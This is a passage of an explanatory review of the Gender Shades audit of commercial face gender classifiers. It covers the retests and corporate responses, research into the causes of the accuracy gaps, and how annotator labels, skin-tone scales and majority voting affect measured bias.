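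The contents of the PPV and TPR columns in the paper's main results table are swapped, so anyone reusing the figures has to be careful with the column names. Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. If "female" is the positive answer, precision is the share of faces called female that belong to women, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of women called female.

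Microsoft's results show this. The table gives a "PPV" of 89.3% for women and 97.4% for men, and a "TPR" of 96.5% for women and 91.7% for men. The benchmark has about 566 women and 704 men. If the "PPV" column is really the share of each sex classified correctly, the counts are as follows.

| | Called female | Called male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 505 | 61 | 566 |
| Men | 18 | 686 | 704 |
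| Total | 523 | 747 | 1,270 |

Of the 523 faces classified as female, 505 (96.6%) belonged to women. Of the 747 classified as male, 686 (91.8%) belonged to men. Both percentages match the values in the column headed "TPR" to within rounding error, so that column contains precision rather than the true positive rate.

The usual meanings of the headings fit the data less well. Under them, the service would have recognised 96.5% of women and 91.7% of men, and its precision for "female" would be 90.3%, but the table gives 89.3%. The South African results rule them out. Microsoft's "TPR" for darker-skinned men there is 84.2%, although the paper says that the service made no errors on men. The figure is below 100% because the faces the service labelled male included misclassified women.

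The paper's text uses "true positive rate" the same way, explaining that a high value for women means an answer of "female" is more likely to be correct. The FPR column is also nonstandard. Its 8.3% for women is the share of faces called male that belonged to women (61 of 747). The usual false positive rate for "female" would be the share of men called female, about 2.6%.

The paper's error rates correctly give the share of each group that the service got wrong, and most reports quote only those rates. But someone who relied on the column labelled "TPR" to check equal opportunity would conclude that Microsoft's service recognised women better than men, when it actually recognised men better.

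### The August 2018 retest

Buolamwini and Gebru's paper named the companies it audited, which many audits avoid doing. The researchers had sent the companies the results, without the company names, on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the public release. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested whether the products had changed. On 21 August 2018 they ran the same 1,270 portraits through the three services again, and added Amazon's Rekognition and a service from Kairos, a small face recognition company. They chose Amazon because police were using its product and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the original audit.

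The table gives the error rate on darker-skinned women, and the gap in percentage points between each service's worst and best subgroups.

| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% | – | 22.5 |
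| Amazon | – | 31.4% | – | 31.4 |

Microsoft's service now misclassified about four of the 271 darker-skinned women instead of 56, and Face++ about 11 instead of 93. IBM's service still misclassified about 46. Accuracy for the other groups did not fall, and each service's overall error rate dropped by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. All three services still misclassified darker-skinned women more often than any other group.

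Amazon misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women (about 85 people), and Kairos misclassified 22.50% (about 61). Neither service misclassified any lighter-skinned men. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66%, lower than the 2017 rates of Face++ and IBM. More than three quarters of Amazon's errors were on darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming the companies pushed them to act. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. In *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019), IBM's Ruchir Puri says that contact with Buolamwini informed the company's new database of a million faces. The photographs came from Flickr users, who had not agreed to this use.

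The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence for the effect of naming companies. Nobody ran the benchmark on their products in 2017, so those products might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Companies also update their products for other reasons.

VentureBeat reports that Microsoft expanded its training data in June 2018 to include more skin tones, genders and ages. The company said this cut errors on darker-skinned people by up to 20 times. The retest independently found a reduction of about 14 times for darker-skinned women, which supports a large improvement. It doesn't show that the service improved as much on other kinds of photographs. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company, but the paper described how to collect them, and IBM had assembled a similar set for its own tests. A company could therefore have tuned its product to official portraits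 of politicians.

The retest left out faces that a service failed to detect. This makes sense when measuring gender classification alone, but it can make a service look more accurate than it is. If a service fails to detect 50 difficult faces that it would have misclassified, its measured error rate falls, although its customers get no usable answer for those people. A full audit would report both the share of each group detected and the share classified correctly.

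### Amazon's objections

Amazon criticized the retest the day after its publication. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* and said that Amazon could not reproduce its results. Some of the objections are much stronger than others.

Wood mainly complained that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition's facial analysis assigns attributes to a face, such as gender or a smile, while its facial recognition compares faces to find matches. Wood said the two use different technology and training data, so testing one can't measure the accuracy of the other. In *Note to Press* (2019), the technology policy think tank ITIF also accused newspapers of confusing the two.

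This is right, since an error rate of 31% in gender classification does not mean that police searches with Rekognition misidentify 31% of darker-skinned women. But it is no defence of the gender classifier, which Amazon was selling and which the retest had measured directly. O'Brien quotes a group of researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who replied that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other". That is a reason to test the other system, but it doesn't mean the other system must be biased too.

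Wood also objected that the paper did not state the confidence threshold, the score below which a user ignores an answer. Raji and Buolamwini had used whichever of the two answers had the higher confidence. The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. When IBM tested its own updated service on similar portraits, it counted only answers with a confidence above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women. The error rate in the retest was 16.97%.

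The lower figure doesn't mean that the service is fairer, because a high threshold discards more images of darker-skinned women if the service is less confident about them, as IBM's was in 2017. Suppose a service is confident about 95 of 100 lighter-skinned men and 50 of 100 darker-skinned women, and is wrong about one of the 95 and one of the 50. Its error rates would be about 1% and 2%, but it would give no answer for half the women. Any report of the error rate has to include the share of each group that the threshold excludes. Wood's post also recommends a 99% threshold for police searches, which are face matching, and gives none for gender classification.

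Customers may not use a threshold at all. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used Rekognition only to find leads and that officers made the decisions. Buolamwini noted in her reply to Amazon that a system can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

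The objection that the researchers had used an outdated version is correct but doesn't undermine the result, because the retest measured the product that customers could buy in August 2018. Amazon made what Wood called a significant set of improvements that November. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had switched.

Amazon's own test is harder to dismiss. The company tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. In a group of 1,000, an error rate of 31% would have meant about 310 mistakes, which a standard statistical test would have detected. The new version may therefore have been much better, or the images may have been easier. Amazon did not say where the images came from and published no error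 rates. It also grouped people by ethnicity instead of skin type. A sample of African Americans can include many people with fairly light skin, which is one reason Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial categories. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the images or the results for each group.

Wood mentioned another test, which compared photographs of parliamentarians with a million other faces and produced no false matches at the 99% threshold. This tested face matching, so it has no bearing on errors in gender classification. The post also omits how many correct matches the system missed at that threshold, which matters because a system that never declared a match would also have no false matches.

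### Withdrawals from the market

The dispute with Amazon ended without a shared test. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon announced limits on selling face recognition to the police. IBM left the market and shut down its service, including gender classification. Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. Amazon's and Microsoft's decisions restricted who could use their products and for what, but did not remove gender classification.

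In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred gender, age and emotional state. Two of the three services in the original audit have now stopped offering the gender classification that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. The products behind the 2017 and 2018 error rates have been updated or closed, so those rates can't be used as estimates for a service on sale in 2026.

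Developers also no longer need a dedicated gender classifier. They can give a photograph to a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, and ask whether the person looks like a woman or a man. The audit's design would still work for such a model, with two additions. The model might refuse to answer, so an auditor would need to record refusals for each subgroup. Counting them as missing data would create the same problem as leaving out undetected faces. The model's answer might also change with the wording of the question, so the auditor would need to repeat the test with several wordings.

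Image services can also assign a gender when users haven't requested one. Buolamwini's testimony includes a screenshot in which a Microsoft service correctly detected Michelle Obama's face but captioned the photograph as showing a "young man". A single screenshot can't provide an error rate, but it shows that testing only the features a company calls gender classification could miss some errors.

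### Face matching in NIST's tests

Face matching produces different errors from gender classification. A matching system calculates how similar two images are and classifies them as the same person if the similarity is above a threshold. It can match images of two different people, which is a false match, or false positive, or fail to match two images of the same person, which is a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

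A service can fail at gender classification but succeed at face matching, or the reverse. It might classify a woman as a man in every photograph and still match all the photographs to each other. It might also classify two women correctly but mistake one for the other.

NIST has run the largest public comparisons of matching systems. In 2019, it measured how often each of 189 algorithms made false matches when comparing two images. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White faces. The rates were often highest for African American women. The figures of 10 to 100 are ratios between groups, whereas the Gender Shades results are absolute error rates, so they can't be compared directly.

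Ratios can be misleading when the underlying rate is very low, but even low rates matter in a large search. Suppose an algorithm falsely matches one in 100,000 pairs of White faces, and police search a gallery of 100,000 photographs for someone who isn't in it. If that person and everyone in the gallery are White, police should expect about one false match. If the rate is 10 times higher for another group, they should expect about 10 from the same search within that group, and if it is 100 times higher, about 100. When an algorithm compares only two images, as when unlocking a phone, the two higher rates mean a false match in one of every 10,000 or 1,000 attempts by a stranger from the same group.

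O'Brien reports that the Washington County office used Rekognition to list the most likely matches among roughly 350,000 mug shots. Without a threshold, such a search returns somebody even when the right person isn't in the gallery. Chris Adzima, a systems analyst at the office, argued that the computer's bias does not affect the outcome because a human makes the final decision. Whether he is right depends on how reliably the officer rejects wrong candidates, which neither the Gender Shades audit nor a test of the algorithm alone can measure.

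The two tasks can also affect each other. Buolamwini pointed out that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. If an investigator looks only through faces that software has classified as female, a woman it misclassified will not appear among the candidates, however good the matching algorithm is. If the 2017 version of IBM's service did as badly on mug shots as on parliamentary portraits, such a search of a gallery it had labelled would miss about a third of the darker-skinned women.

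NIST continues to test matching algorithms. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the leading algorithms had changed in the September 2026 results but differences between demographic groups persisted. These results cover one-to-one comparisons, so they are not evidence about current gender classifiers. The remaining differences may not be as large as in 2019. A buyer would need the current false match and false non-match rates for each group, at the threshold they intend to use.

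## What the Gender Shades gaps say about labels

An audit of gender classification involves two sets of labels. The company used one to train its service, and the auditor uses the other to count errors and sort people into groups. Biased training labels could have caused the gaps in Gender Shades, and mistakes in the audit's own labels could have made those gaps look larger or smaller than they were.

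The audit could not test the training labels, because none of the three companies disclosed what data it had used. Causes other than biased labels could produce the same errors. The training photographs may have included too few darker-skinned women, or cameras set up for lighter skin may have recorded darker faces with less detail. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that dark skin may not be fully responsible, because it may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. Researchers have since tested some of these explanations by changing one feature of a face at a time.

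### Changing only the skin tone

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM tested the company's own service as it stood in August 2018. The original benchmark's terms of use did not allow them to use it directly, so they collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. The service correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women, a gap of 16 percentage points.

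The researchers separated each image into brightness and colour. Nearly all the variation in skin tone was in the brightness, so they changed only that. One method shifted the face's brightness by a fixed amount. A slower method produced more natural-looking images by matching the whole range of brightness in the skin to another person's. The service scores each face from 0 (female) to 1 (male), and most scores barely changed.

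| | Fixed shift | Matched range |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women whose score changed by 0.1 or less after lightening | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Darker-skinned women classified correctly only after lightening | 5 of 212 | 9 of 212 |
| Lighter-skinned women whose score changed by 0.1 or less after darkening | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Lighter-skinned women misclassified only after darkening | 0 of 296 | 2 of 296 |

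Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. But the service originally misclassified only about 37 of the darker-skinned women, so nine corrections are about a quarter of those errors. The more natural method also moved the average score towards "female" by a small but statistically significant amount. Skin tone therefore seems to contribute to the gap, but only as a minor cause.

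The experiment does not rule out an effect of cameras, because brightening an underexposed photograph does not restore the detail it lost.

Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, found a consistent effect of skin tone in newer services. They used an image generator to recreate 30,000 celebrity portraits, then darkened or lightened the skin in each one. The table gives the percentage of faces that each service classified correctly.

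| Service | Women, darker | Women, unchanged | Women, lighter | Men, darker | Men, unchanged | Men, lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 94.8 | 90.7 |
| Microsoft | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 97.7 | 95.8 | 92.6 |
| Clarifai | 93.0 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 85.9 | 80.1 |

All three services were more likely to classify a face as male when the skin was darker, which made them less accurate on women and more accurate on men. Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, but that low error rate may reflect this tendency rather than an ability to classify darker faces accurately.

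Darkening the skin lowered the services' accuracy on women by 0.7 to 2.3 points, far less than the gaps of 2017. The generator also sometimes changed the background or the direction of a person's gaze. Celebrity portraits are easy images for these services, so the effect could be larger on other photographs.

### Hair, make-up and the shape of the face

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the darker-skinned women IBM's service misclassified had short hair. They labelled hair length by hand and compared the service's accuracy on women with different hair lengths.

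| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

By their count, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, against 46% of the lighter-skinned women. If both groups had the lighter-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, the accuracy gap would shrink from about 15 points to about 11, so hair length would explain a little over a quarter of it. The estimate is rough because the accuracies by hair length don't quite add up to the overall figures in the paper.

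The researchers then trained new classifiers on faces cropped to leave out the hair. One correctly classified 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women, and a stronger one 82% and 98%. The researchers conclude from this that hair does not drive the gap. The result shows that a gap can arise without any information about hair, but IBM's service, whose input images included hair, may still have used it.

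In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give hair a much larger role. They used an image generator to create 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, with other features kept as similar as possible. Crowdworkers judged every face, and their answers on gender served as the reference labels.

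The team tested two neural networks, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a set of Flickr photographs chosen for racial balance. Both networks made more errors on women with short hair. Facial hair, make-up and age also mattered, while skin colour had a negligible effect. But the same networks did much worse on darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits, as the commercial services had. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that hair length explains the difference. In the portraits, hair length correlates with skin colour, so a bias against short-haired women can look like a bias against darker-skinned women.

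The two teams even disagree about how many of the lighter-skinned women in the portraits have short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost none do, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues counted nearly half. They must have defined short hair differently, so any estimate of how much of the gaps hair length explains depends on how someone labeled it.

The comparison of generated faces has other weaknesses. When the researchers made a dark-skinned face look female, the generator tended to add earrings, which a classifier could use to recognise women it might otherwise misclassify. The comparison also kept facial structure the same for both skin tones, so a network could pass and still do badly on real women from Senegal or Rwanda if their features were rare in its training data. All the researchers had ties to Amazon Web Services, whose gender classifier had done badly in the 2018 retest,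 and they tested no commercial service.

Make-up may matter because of where training photographs come from. Muthukumar and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA and found that the smallest parts of a face it needed to classify the face as female were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks. Park and He report a correlation of −0.79 between CelebA's labels for "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male", so lipstick is an easy shortcut for a model to learn. A model that relies on lipstick could fail on women without make-up even if every gender label in its training data were correct.

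Newer models have similar problems. In 2025 Sony released FHIBE, a collection of photographs of nearly 2,000 paid volunteers from more than 80 countries. According to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*, some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and this was linked to greater variety in their hairstyles using the dataset. The post *FHIBE* adds that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, misgendered people based on hairstyle and presentation.

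### The number of women in the training data

The most common explanation for the gaps is composition bias, meaning that the companies trained their services on too few darker-skinned women. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) tested this idea on seven racial groups by training five neural networks on FairFace and evaluating them on other images from the same collection.

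The table gives the number of training images for four groups of women and the average accuracy of four of the five networks. It leaves out the fifth, which was right about only 56% of all women and so had learned little.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 6,137 | 82.7% |
| East Asian women | 6,141 | 92.2% |
| White women | 7,826 | 91.8% |
| Middle Eastern women | 2,847 | 94.3% |

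Every network was least accurate on Black women. The training data, FairFace, had almost exactly as many images of Black women as of East Asian women, and more than twice as many as of Middle Eastern women, so a shortage of images in FairFace can't explain this. However, the networks were pretrained on other image collections, and the mix of people in those may have played a part.

Krishnan and colleagues also trained the networks on a second collection, UTKFace, which contains more men than women. Accuracy fell for every group, to an average of 60.6% for Black women and 70.0% for White women, although UTKFace has slightly more training images of Black women. Its training set was also less than an eighth the size of FairFace's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the imbalance from that of having less data.

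The researchers suspect that facial structure is the cause. They marked 68 points on each of 7,000 faces and had a program sort the faces into two clusters by the positions of the points. One cluster contained 92% of the Black faces and about 37% of the others. When they sorted only the Black faces, men and women mostly fell into the same cluster, and they took this as a sign that the two are hard to tell apart. But they did not repeat this step for any other group, so their results don't show whether White or Indian men and women would have separated more clearly. They also did not check whether the networks made their errors on the faces whose points were most alike.

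Labeling errors could also explain the result. FairFace's gender labels record how strangers in photographs looked to annotators. If annotators mistook Black women for men more often than they mistook other women for men, the networks would have learned from some of those mistakes. Similar mistakes in the test labels could have lowered the measured accuracy further. Krishnan and colleagues did not test for this.

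Microsoft's results improved in 2018 after it expanded its training data. This fits the explanation that the composition of the training data caused the gaps better than it fits the other explanations. It isn't proof, because new photographs also come with new labels.

### An experiment that would isolate labels

Biased labels could have caused the gaps only if annotators labelled many darker-skinned women in the training data as men. Under the flip model's majority rule, they would have had to mislabel about half or more of the women with a particular kind of face, for example darker-skinned women with very short hair. This could happen if crowdworkers judged photographs of strangers at a glance. It is much less likely if the labels came from names or records, as they could for celebrities.

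A company could settle the question for its own service in four steps:

1. Ask the people in the training photographs for their gender, and use their answers as reference labels.
2. Compare the original labels with these answers, and check whether errors are more common for darker-skinned women.
3. Train the same network several times on the original labels and several times on the corrected ones, using identical photographs and settings.
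4. Test all the networks on new photographs of people who have also stated their gender.

Suppose the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women is 30 points with the original labels and 20 with the corrected ones. The labels would then account for 10 points, and something else would cause the other 20. Repeating the experiment with more photographs of darker-skinned women would show how much of those 20 points comes from composition bias. Chen and Joo's relabelling of smiling faces is the nearest existing example, but no one has published such a test for the services in Gender Shades.

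Outsiders could still test whether annotators are likely to mistake darker-skinned women for men more often than they do lighter-skinned women. They could show annotators photographs of people who have reported their own gender or pronouns, and measure how often the annotators guess wrong for each group. If the error rate were no higher for darker-skinned women, biased labels would become an unlikely cause of the gaps.

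### "Female" and "male" in the audit

The audit's three annotators judged gender from names and titles as well as appearance. This makes their labels more independent of the services, which saw only the photographs. The study with generated faces had no names or titles to check against, because its images did not show real people. If the crowdworkers and a network both took a short-haired woman for a man, the study recorded no error.

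The 2018 retest can be used to check the audit's gender labels. Microsoft's results differed from the labels for only about four of the 271 darker-skinned women, down from about 56 in 2017. If dozens of labels had been wrong, the improved service's results would have differed from them, unless it had learned the same mistakes. Wrong gender labels therefore can't explain the 2017 result.

The labels are less informative about transgender and nonbinary people. "Female" in the audit means the annotators perceived someone as a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru call this view of gender reductionist, but kept two categories because the services offered only two answers. Neither answer is correct for a nonbinary person, so the audit can't count errors for nonbinary people. For a transgender woman, the label would probably be right if the annotators knew her name and title, but it might be wrong if they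 had only a photograph. The benchmark doesn't identify transgender people, so a service could score perfectly in all four subgroups and still misgender most of them.

Many datasets have weaker gender labels than the audit's. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, labelled generated faces and CelebA images by a majority vote of three annotators, again with two categories. FHIBE instead records the pronouns its participants report. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, the paper that describes FHIBE, explains that people are more likely to share their pronouns publicly than their gender identity, which can be sensitive. With pronouns, an auditor can count how often a service contradicts people's stated pronouns and how many people use pronouns that match neither "female" nor "male".

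### "Lighter" and "darker" as labels

The skin type labels are harder to defend. Dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin burns and tans, originally for White patients. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* notes that types V and VI came later and that the scale correlates poorly with measurements of skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that three of the six types can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves only coarse distinctions for everyone else. Doctors normally determine skin type with a questionnaire or an instrument that measures reflected light, but the audit's annotators and dermatologist worked from portraits.

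The Gender Shades paper does not report how often its annotators agreed. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found this omission to be common in a review of 50 computer vision papers with skin tone labels. Only nine, not including Gender Shades, described their procedure in full, measured disagreement between annotators and reported how many people had each skin tone.

Barrett and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 165 people rated skin tones. Some used the Fitzpatrick scale and others the ten-step Monk scale, which Google released in 2022 to cover a wider range of skin. The scale ran from light to dark for some people and from dark to light for others. Each person gave a lower and an upper limit for every image, and the width of that range measured their uncertainty.

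The choice of scale did not significantly affect how well annotators agreed. The order of the scale affected their uncertainty, and they generally gave narrower ranges when it started with the darkest tone. Annotators agreed more about faces than about close-up images of skin. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may use a face to judge race and then choose a tone to match, in which case the extra agreement could come from a shared assumption. The annotators' own skin tone made no significant difference, but 78% of them were White and the study used only 23 images, so it could have missed an effect.

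Other studies find that annotators agree on roughly how dark a person's skin is, but often disagree on the exact category. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators using the Monk scale and a ten-page protocol chose the same tone for 38.8% of the images in a validation set, and were within one step of each other for 88%. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators using the Fitzpatrick scale put patients in nearly the same order from light to dark, with a score of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Their agreement on the actual types was much lower, with a weighted kappa between 0.29 and 0.63 depending on the pair. This suggests that some annotators consistently chose darker types than others, a systematic difference that more images would not average out.

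Instruments measure skin tone more reliably than people do. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, two people who rated the same patients in a clinic on the Monk scale had a weighted kappa of 0.75. Agreement between repeated readings with a colour-measuring device was 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

An auditor with only photographs can't use such a device, but can calculate a similar measure from the pixels. The individual typology angle is

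ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π,

where L* is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and b* runs from blue to yellow. One convention counts angles above 28° as Fitzpatrick types I to III and the rest as types IV to VI. The calculation removes the annotator's judgement but still depends on the lighting. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a collection of labelled face images, includes two photographs in which Barack Obama appears to have different skin tones. Its creators chose to label ethnicity instead, the kind of category that Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided. Thong and colleagues add that lightness is only part of skin colour, and recommend also measuring how red or yellow the skin is.

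The audit combined the six skin types into two groups, so confusing types I and II doesn't change a person's group, but confusing types III and IV does. Annotators find types III and IV especially hard to tell apart. The three non-experts who labelled images for Lafargue and colleagues agreed on them so rarely that the researchers merged the two types. The audit's choice of countries and its use of a dermatologist reduced this risk.

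### People counted in the wrong group

Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make the gap in error rates between those groups look smaller. Suppose an audit tests 1,000 darker-skinned and 1,000 lighter-skinned women, and a service misclassifies 30% of the first group and 2% of the second. If annotators put a random 10% of each group in the other, the measured error rates would be about 27% and 5%, and the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to about 22.

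| Group according to the audit | Actually darker-skinned | Actually lighter-skinned | Misclassified | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 900 | 100 | 270 + 2 = 272 | 27.2% |
| Lighter-skinned | 100 | 900 | 30 + 18 = 48 | 4.8% |

When the groups are the same size and annotators put a share m of each in the wrong group, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by (1 − 2m). Here m is 0.1, so the real gap of 28 points is measured as 22.4.

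The 2017 results suggest that few darker-skinned women were mislabeled as lighter-skinned. If 10% of the women in the lighter group had really been darker-skinned, and Microsoft's service had misclassified the gender of more than 20% of them, those errors alone would have put the group's error rate above 2%. The measured rate was 1.7%, but that is only about five women, so it does not set a firm limit on how many were mislabeled.

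Labeling mistakes can widen a gap, or create one, when they are more likely for people whom the service misclassifies. Poor lighting, for instance, can make a face look darker and make its gender harder to classify. Suppose a service misclassifies 100 of 1,000 women in each skin-tone group, so there is no real gap. If annotators wrongly label 50 of the misclassified lighter-skinned women as darker-skinned, the measured error rates become 14.3% for darker-skinned women (150 of 1,050) and 5.3% for lighter-skinned women (50 of 950).

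In Gender Shades, this could have happened mainly in the South African portraits. In each of the other countries, nearly everyone fell into one skin group, so doubtful cases were probably rare. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's service misclassified about 37 of 154 darker-skinned women and none of 27 lighter-skinned women. Because the second group is so small, moving seven of the misclassified women into it would remove the gap, and both groups would have an error rate of about 20%. For Face++, about 12 women would have to be moved. But the dermatologist would have had to place lighter-skinned women in the darker group only when the services misclassified their gender, which is unlikely because the portraits were consistently lit.

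## Collecting and combining labels from people who disagree

In Gender Shades, a dermatologist assigned the final skin types. Few dataset creators can have an expert check every item, so they usually ask several annotators about each one and then combine the answers. How they do this affects whether a bias ends up in the final labels.

### Questions, context and test items

A question such as "Is this hateful?" leaves annotators to decide what counts. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, broke the question into smaller ones and required annotators to highlight the hateful language and its target. This lets researchers check whether each annotator's answers are consistent. Careful annotators may disagree about a tweet, but one who calls it hateful and can't identify a target has probably misunderstood the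 task.

In a pilot with 4,668 tweets, annotators labelled many pornographic tweets as hateful. More annotators per tweet would probably not have fixed such a common misunderstanding. The team rewrote the guidelines and collected labels for another 4,999 tweets, but they analysed only this second set, so the study doesn't show how much the new guidelines helped. Ali and colleagues compared five-point and yes-or-no scales and found that the answer format matters too.

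Context such as a tweet's dialect can help annotators, but it can also lead them to make assumptions. Barrett and colleagues suspect this happens when a visible face suggests a person's race. Researchers can test for it in a small trial by showing the extra context to only half the annotators and checking whether it changes the labels more for one group than for another.

Many projects screen annotators with test questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four examples on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed as its test. Easy questions identify people who haven't understood the task, without penalising reasonable disagreement about hard cases. But if the earlier annotators shared a bias, the test may exclude people who don't share it.

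### Choosing and describing annotators

Crowdworkers are often an unrepresentative group. When Barrett and colleagues recruited Americans on a crowdsourcing platform to label skin tones, 84.2% of them were White. Adding 12 people recruited through social channels and personal networks lowered the share only to 78.2%. In a 2021 study, Sap and colleagues instead set quotas so that two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each of the 571 posts. Quotas bring in a range of people, but two ratings are weak evidence of what a whole group thinks of a post.

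The number of annotators can also be misleading. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments, had 170 annotators, about 65% of them with a university degree. The annotators gave an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5. The less active half therefore gave at most about 12% of the labels, so the dataset mostly reflects the opinions of the other 85 people.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated the effect of recruiting a mix of annotators that doesn't match the population. They started with real labels for 3,000 tweets and imagined a population with equal numbers of two types of people. One type was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount. They trained models on labels from a balanced pool,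 with six annotators of each type per tweet, and from pools in which the less easily offended type outnumbered the other by two or three to one.

The unbalanced pools hardly affected the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms. But their predicted probabilities became less accurate, and the error grew with the difference between the two types. For example, a model might correctly classify a tweet as inoffensive to most people but estimate that 20% would be offended when the real figure is 35%. This matters if moderators use the probability to decide which posts to review first.

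Eckman and colleagues then corrected a pool with six annotators of one type and three of the other by counting each of the three twice. For offensive language, the probabilities became about as accurate as with the balanced pool. For hate speech, which few annotators reported, the correction didn't help overall, although it seemed to help on the tweets that split annotators most evenly. The simulation also assumed that researchers know each annotator's type, but in real data the disagreement may come from a trait that nobody recorded. And if the few annotators from a group are unusual, counting them twice gives their quirks more influence on the labels.

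Who should annotate depends on whose judgement the labels should represent. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) used two annotators without medical training to capture the patient's point of view. They trained on 200 health questions in three rounds, met after each round to settle differences, and then labelled 1,296 more. Such meetings make labels more consistent, but they also teach annotators to interpret cases the same way. Both annotators were graduates from Pakistan, so they represent a narrow range of patients.

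Dataset creators can preserve much of this information by keeping every original answer, with a code for the person who gave it. They can still calculate a majority label later, but if they keep only that label, nobody can recover the individual answers. They also need to report who the annotators were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of papers from 2018 to 2025, distinguishes crowdworkers, the papers' own authors and other groups such as students or experts. It has a separate category for papers that don't report where their annotators came from.

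### Majority voting

Suppose three annotators each have an error rate of e on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, make errors independently, and are each wrong 20% of the time. Their majority vote is then wrong 10.4% of the time, about half the error rate of one annotator. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time, so voting makes the labels worse. Voting removes no errors when all the annotators make the same mistakes.

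| Annotators per item | Majority wrong, 20% independent errors | Majority wrong, 60% independent errors | Majority wrong, 20% shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 64.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68.3% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 73.3% | 20% |

Annotators are unlikely to be wrong 60% of the time across a whole dataset, since they would do better by guessing. But they could be wrong that often on one kind of item, such as harmless jokes in a dialect that most of them don't know. If they err independently on 60% of those jokes and 20% of other posts, the gap between the error rates of the majority-vote labels is 40 percentage points with one annotator, 54 with three and 71 with nine.

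Majority voting can widen the gap in error rates between two groups even when each annotator is usually right about both. If each annotator wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts in one dialect and 40% in another, with independent errors, the gap is 10 points with one annotator, 13.6 with three and 16.8 with nine. It falls back to 13.6 with 25 annotators and to about 2 with 101.

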